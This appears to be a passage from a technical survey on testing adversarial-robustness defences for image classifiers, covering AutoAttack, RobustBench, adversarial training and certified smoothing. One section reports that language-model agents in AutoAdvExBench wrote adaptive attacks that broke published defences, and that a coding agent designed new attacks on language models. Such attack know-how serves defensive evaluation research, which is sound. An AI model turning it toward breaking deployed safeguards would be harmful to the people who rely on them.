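Each attack leaves 40% accuracy, but together they leave 25%. Write $r_a(x) = 1$ if the model is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The combined accuracy is the left side of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a r_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x r_a(x),$$

while a paper that gives only the result of its strongest attack reports the right side. With two attacks that each leave 40%, the combined accuracy could be anything from 0% to 40%.

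On trained models the difference is usually smaller than in this example. For another of Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 models, the two best attacks separately reduced accuracy to 29.7% and 29.1%, and all four together reduced it to 26.9%. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at $\epsilon = 8$, combining the attacks changed the result for only one image in 10,000.

Randomised defences need a different rule, because every extra attack gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake, even if the attack leaves the image unchanged. Croce and Hein therefore ran randomised models five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average.

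Comparing attacks image by image also shows what results to expect from a model that doesn't hide its gradients. Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry's method and checked whether it had learned to hide its gradients, as networks can when the attack used in training takes only one step and doesn't start from a random point. At $\epsilon = 8$, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images, so accuracy against the two attacks combined was 46.8%. Against the defences it broke, SPSA caused errors on a large share of the images where the original tests had found none.

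Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", and later attacks found more errors in models of this kind. Mądry's team had reported 47.0% accuracy under attack for their own CIFAR-10 network, and a better attack by Croce and Hein lowered it by only three percentage points, to 44.0%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack carries out much of this work automatically. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

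| Attack | How it works | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD-T | The same, with another loss and nine target classes | 900 steps |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine target classes | 900 steps |
| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients | 5,000 queries |

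APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set points, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved, it usually halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

The other loss is the difference of logits ratio. In its non-targeted form, with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest logits, it is

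$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the true class has a logit of 18 and the next two classes have 9 and 3, the loss is $-(18-9)/(18-3) = -0.6$. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves it at $-0.6$, so inflating the logits can't flatten this loss.

On 49 non-random models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than their developers had reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. In 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 points. No single component would have been enough. On one CIFAR-10 model, for example, accuracy was 89.5% under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-T. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

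RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. It also accepts stronger attacks from other researchers and lowers a model's score if one succeeds.

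These rules exclude most of the defences in the earlier sections. Rounding has zero gradients, random resizing and DiffPure give different outputs for the same image, and PixelDefend optimises the image before classifying it. The High-level Guided Denoiser would be allowed, but AutoAttack should break it easily, since ordinary PGD did.

The rules exclude some models because AutoAttack isn't reliable on them. Against a defence that rounds pixel values, for example, only Square can make progress, and its 5,000 queries are far fewer than SPSA often needs.

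For random defences, Croce and Hein offer a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step. It leaves out FAB, whose images, like those of DeepFool and C&W, are only just misclassified. This version gave a lower accuracy than previously reported in all nine of their tests. But AutoAttack missed most of the errors in the random-transformation defence of Sitawarin and colleagues, and many of those in DiffPure. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random or purifying defence is robust, and the defence still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

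### Whether software can design the attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence.

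That is a good argument against relying on AutoAttack, which runs the same program on every model. A language model agent can also automate attacks, but it can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course on breaking defences. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget ($\epsilon = 8$ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and 1,000 images. It breaks a defence if its altered images reduce accuracy to less than half its value without an attack.

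The agent worked through four stages, and the best language model in the March 2025 version, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent began any attack. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. This failure to handle old code doesn't show that designing attacks needs human insight.

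The later failures better support the view of Tramèr's team. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for an attack. Even giving it the published paper that explained how to break the defence didn't help much.

The results improved quickly. In the final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July, the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of the real ones and 87% of the simplified ones. *AutoAdvExBench* shows that agents can automate some adaptive attacks, although they still failed on most real defences.

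How far it contradicts the claim is less clear. Some of the defences had published breaks that the language models may have seen in training, and researchers had planned the four stages for the agent. But 100% may not be achievable. Several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models keep more than half of their accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, so the agent could be counted as failing against such a defence even if the agent's attack was excellent.

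*Claudini* (2026) reported that a coding agent had designed new white-box attack algorithms that beat automatically tuned versions of existing ones. The attacks targeted language models, and the aim was to find algorithms that work on many models rather than an attack suited to one defence. The result suggests that the 2025 figures understate what newer agents could do, but it doesn't settle whether agents can break new image defences.

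Agents are already cheap enough to add to a test. In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Anyone can confirm an agent's successful attack by checking the size of the changes and running the altered images through the defended model. The tester learns very little from a failed attack, though, because the agent may only have been unable to run the code.

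## Comparing with adversarially trained models

At $\epsilon = 2$, the three defences broken in 2018 kept about 1% accuracy or less. Newer transformation defences should be compared with adversarial training, which sets the standard. A transformation defence should keep more accuracy than an adversarially trained network under an attack that is at least as strong and has the same budget, without losing more accuracy on clean images. At $\epsilon = 2$, it should keep more than about 43%, which Shafahi and colleagues reached in 2019 with a ResNet-50 trained on four graphics processors.

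### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

A non-targeted attack searches for the maximum loss, so adversarial training runs PGD-$K$ on the current network for every batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training takes roughly $K+1$ times as long as usual. Xie's denoising network, trained with 30 steps, required 31 times as much computation as ordinary training and ran on 128 processors.

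Training on a weaker attack takes less computation but can fail badly. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on one-step targeted attacks. The networks resisted one-step attacks, but an iterative attack broke them completely.

Qin and colleagues measured what goes wrong. For each image, they looked for the point within the budget where the loss differs most from a straight-line prediction:

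$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\big|.$$

On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8$, $\gamma$ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. When $\gamma$ is large, the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss nearby, so an attack with few steps fails even though adversarial examples exist.

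### Free training

Backpropagation works backwards from the output to the first layer, and the same pass can compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels. PGD-based training uses only the pixel gradients from its $K$ attack passes and then runs another pass for the weights. Shafahi and colleagues use both sets of gradients from every pass, and call this "free" adversarial training:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
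2. Use the weight gradients to lower the loss.
3. Use the pixel gradients to raise it, by moving each value of $\delta$ by $\epsilon$ according to the gradient's sign and clipping to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all, then move to the next batch and keep $\delta$.

Without the repeats, each image would get only one attack step each time its batch came up. To keep the total computation constant, free training makes $m$ times fewer passes through the dataset. With $m = 4$, a schedule of 92 passes becomes 23, with four updates on every batch.

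The attack is cruder than PGD. Since $\delta$ starts at zero and moves in steps of $\epsilon$, each of its values is $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$. The attack also uses a gradient computed with the weights from before the latest update. When a new batch arrives, $\delta$ still holds the perturbation for the previous images, so it is little more than an arbitrary starting point for the new ones.

On CIFAR-10, training with this crude attack gave about the same robustness as seven-step PGD training in much less time. Free training with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes and reached 46.2% accuracy under PGD-100 at $\epsilon = 8$, while seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.3%. Clean accuracy was slightly lower with free training (86.0% against 87.3%).

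### The standard at ε = 2

Shafahi and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each run took about 50 hours. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, later added two results for the same network and budget:

| Training of ResNet-50 | No attack | PGD-100, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
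| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial concurrent training | 68.2% | 44.3% |

Robust accuracy is highest with $m = 4$ repeats. More repeats lower both clean and robust accuracy. Using $m = 2$ instead of 4 raises clean accuracy by 6.8 points but lowers robust accuracy by 7.1 points.

Concurrent training improves on both figures. It trains an ordinary network and a robust one together, and each learns partly to match the other's predictions. The ordinary network trains on clean images, and the robust one trains on images perturbed to raise a loss that includes the disagreement between the two networks. Only the robust network is used after training, so the method adds no time to classifying an image.

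For the free $m = 4$ network, PGD-50 and PGD-100 both give 43.4% after rounding, so a longer attack of this kind would change little. Arani and colleagues found that accuracy for their standard model rose slightly with longer attacks, from 42.13% after 10 steps to 42.36% after 100. A longer attack shouldn't do worse, but with a budget of two levels and a fixed step of one level, it probably keeps moving around near its best image and sometimes ends on a slightly worse one. Keeping the best image found would fix this, though the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

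But these are upper limits from PGD alone. An attack that also tried several losses and target classes would probably lower the 43.4% by a few points, but it would not bring that figure close to the 1% of the broken defences.

### From 32% to 60% at ε = 4

At twice the budget, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training on three network sizes with a two-step version of PGD training:

| Network and training | No attack | PGD-100, ε = 4 | Training time |
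|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, free | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 hours |
| ResNet-101, free | 63.3% | 34.3% | about 85 hours |
| ResNet-152, free | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 120 hours |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours |

PGD-2 training is better than free training on the same network, by about 4.5 points, but takes 3.5 times as long. Free training can make up nearly all of the difference with a deeper network and still finish sooner, although the deeper network is then slower to use. (The published clean accuracy is exactly 64.446% both for this ResNet-152 and for the ResNet-50 trained at $\epsilon = 2$, which is either a coincidence or a copying slip.)

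Qin and colleagues raised the figure to 47% in the same year, also with a ResNet-152. Instead of training on attacked images, they added two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\big|,$$

where $\delta$ is the change at which the straight-line prediction is worst. The reason this works is a simple bound. For any change $\delta$ within the budget,

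$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x),$$

so if both terms on the right are small for every such change, no attack can raise the loss much. Finding the worst $\delta$ takes fewer steps than a full training attack, which made training five times faster on 128 of Google's TPU processors.

The 47% comes from a non-targeted attack on the first 1,000 test images, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. On CIFAR-10, a search over all target classes lowered the method's accuracy by another two points, so 47% is probably slightly too high, but it is still a clear improvement on 36%.

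In lists of results for this test, the next record is 58.6%, from Smooth Adversarial Training, a 2020 method that replaces a network's kinked activation functions with smooth ones. Qin and colleagues had also used a smooth activation function, because their penalty needs a smooth loss. RobustBench does not offer the 47% or 58.6% model for download, so neither has an AutoAttack score there to compare with newer results.

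RobustBench's own table of downloadable ImageNet models appears on PyPI, the public index of Python software. In the May 2026 copy, these models lead at $\epsilon = 4$:

| Model | Architecture | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ARES | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
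| ARES | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| Best ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Undefended | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Swin-L is a large vision transformer, and ARES is a library of robust models. RobustBench evaluates models on 5,000 ImageNet images, so the top model's lead of 0.12 percentage points amounts to six images. No ImageNet model in the table is newer than 2024.

Most of the improvement since 2019 seems to come from larger networks and longer training. One 2023 paper in the table trained the same ConvNeXt design in four sizes, and robust accuracy rose with size from 49.5% to 52.4%, 56.1% and 57.7%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that ARES trained its Swin-L, which has 197 million parameters, for 300 passes through the data with heavy image augmentation. The training attack had only three PGD steps, so a short attack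 can be enough at $\epsilon = 4$.

A network's robustness depends on its wiring as well as its size. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared 1,000 small architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that those with more connections between layers were more robust. They used free adversarial training for their ImageNet models and report that the resulting designs were more accurate than ResNets under PGD attack.

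The PyPI table has no column for extra training data, so readers can't tell whether a gain came from a better method or from more images. According to RobustBench, the top CIFAR-100 model used 50 million synthetic images. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cites such results as a reason to train on much more data, and attributes slow progress toward this to the computation that repeated attacks require. The table also leaves out models that nobody has submitted or released, so its top model may not be the most robust ImageNet model ever trained.

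### Why PGD and AutoAttack scores need separate columns

AutoAttack's four attacks usually find errors that PGD misses. ARES ran both attacks on four of its models, on the same 1,000 images at $\epsilon = 4$, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports the results and confirms them independently:

| Model | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
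| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |

The difference between PGD and AutoAttack scores varies too much between models to convert one into the other. Listing both in one column can also reverse a ranking. The ResNet-101's 46.5% under PGD would place it above the transformer XCiT-M12, which PyPI lists at 45.2% under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-101 scores only 42.2%.

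Even AutoAttack scores for the same model can differ when they are measured on different images. The ARES Swin-L scores 62.3% on these 1,000 images but 59.56% on RobustBench. Sampling error could explain most of the 2.7-point gap, since the standard error is 1.5 points on the 1,000 images and 0.7 on RobustBench's larger set. Claiming a two-point improvement for a defence therefore requires a comparison on the same images.

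### The price

At $\epsilon = 2$, free training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.0% to 64.4%, adding 5,796 errors on the 50,000 unattacked validation images. Concurrent training reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.6 points to 7.8.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points and a worst case of 20.5. The average is probably slightly too low, because the 30 "robust" models seem to include the undefended ResNet-50. Their mean clean accuracy of 73.12% matches the PyPI table only if that network is included, since the 29 defended models average 73.01%. Without it, the average loss is about 8.8 points. The undefended network is probably also the one "robust" ImageNet model reported to beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points.

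The ordinary ResNets in this comparison used their original training recipes. Better recipes exist, and with them the measured loss in accuracy would be larger. However, the robust Swin-L now has higher clean accuracy than the undefended ResNet-50, so a user who can run a larger network may gain robustness without losing accuracy compared with an older system.

Adversarial training doesn't make a network robust in general. On ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, PyPI lists the undefended ResNet-50 at 39.5% accuracy and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 at 36.1%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger gap on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, where the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly and three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. It also reports that adversarial training does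 help on average over CIFAR-10's various kinds of image damage.

Robust networks still disagree with people about what some images show. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 60 participants chose between two labels for images generated to make pairs of robust models disagree. On the images generated for its own pairs, each model predicted participants' choices 49% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them 85% to 87% of the time. These images were chosen to expose disagreement, so the result exaggerates how often it happens. But 17 RobustBench models that played no part in generating the images agreed with participants only 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among participants.

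### Certified accuracy

All the robust accuracies so far are upper limits, but randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each and returns the most common label. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved how large a perturbation can be without changing that label.

Suppose the network gives the right label on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving the image by a distance $r$, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, can lower that share at worst to

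$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a guarantee at radius 3 requires $p$ to be above 99.87%. On the 0–1 pixel scale, $\sigma = 1$ is noise with a standard deviation of 255 levels, so the network must almost always be right on images that are mostly noise. Halving $\sigma$ doesn't help, because the guarantee would then allow at most one error per billion noisy copies, an error rate too low to verify with any practical number of copies.

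Shafahi and colleagues quote Cohen's result as 12% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, and call this roughly equivalent to $\epsilon = 2$. The attacker's largest possible change at $\epsilon = 2$ moves all 150,528 values by two levels, and its length is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 388 \times 0.00784 \approx 3.04 .$$

A ball of radius 3 therefore covers every change up to $\epsilon = 1.97$. Accuracy on the certified images is guaranteed to be at least 12% under any attack of that size, known or unknown.

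A radius of 3 also allows changes that $\epsilon = 2$ forbids, such as turning three whole pixels from black to white. Smoothing has to withstand those changes too, so its true accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ could be much higher than 12%. The free network's 43.4% is an upper limit and Cohen's 12% is a lower one, so the two figures don't show which network is more robust.

Randomised smoothing is itself a random input transformation, and it gives a provable guarantee that a defender can offer when an attack-based test isn't convincing. RobustBench normally excludes random defences, but its maintainers make an exception for those with such a guarantee and name Cohen's as an example.

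### Transformation defences against this standard

The best compression defence that Räber's team tested was the CRDR codec at high realism, which reached 62.0% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 36.9% at $\epsilon = 2$. Shafahi's ResNet-50 had scored higher on both six years earlier, with 64.4% and 43.4%, without a codec.

DiffPure is more competitive with adversarially trained models. In Lee and Kim's tests with a ResNet-50 classifier, it had 71.5% clean accuracy and 38.7% at $\epsilon = 4$. Both figures are higher than those of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench, although the attack on DiffPure was short. The ResNet-101 from ARES has 71.0% and 42.2% respectively, and it classifies an image far faster than DiffPure. Anyone with enough compute to run DiffPure can also run the robust Swin-L, which is about 20 points more robust.

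A defender could also put a transformation in front of an adversarially trained network. This can help a lot against attackers who don't know about the transformation, as random resizing did in the NIPS 2017 competition. In tests with informed attackers, however, both CRDR and diffusion purification made the adversarially trained networks behind them less accurate.

MeanSparse is a related case, although it alters features inside the network instead of the image. It removes small variations in each feature around its average, much as rounding removes small differences between pixels. Its inventors added it to networks that were already adversarially trained, and AutoAttack scores went up. Then an attack with BPDA brought them back down:

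| Dataset, at ε = 8 | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse's apparent gain of about two points became a small loss on both datasets. RobustBench now ranks models by the best known attack instead of AutoAttack alone, but *VanillaBench* still lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. On ImageNet, MeanSparse is 0.6 points below the original Swin-L and 0.3 below the original ConvNeXt-L in the PyPI table.

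A transformation can make a robust network worse by changing the images so that they no longer resemble the ones it trained on. If the transformation also spoils the attacker's gradient, the damage may not show in the measured accuracy. A tester should therefore measure the robust network alone, then attack the combination in several ways, including with adversarial examples computed on the network alone.

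MixedNUTS shows that adding a component to a robust network can be worthwhile. It combines a robust classifier with a more accurate, less robust one. Compared with the ARES Swin-L, its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher and its robust accuracy is 1.1 points lower. A tester can measure the gain in clean accuracy without trusting any attack.
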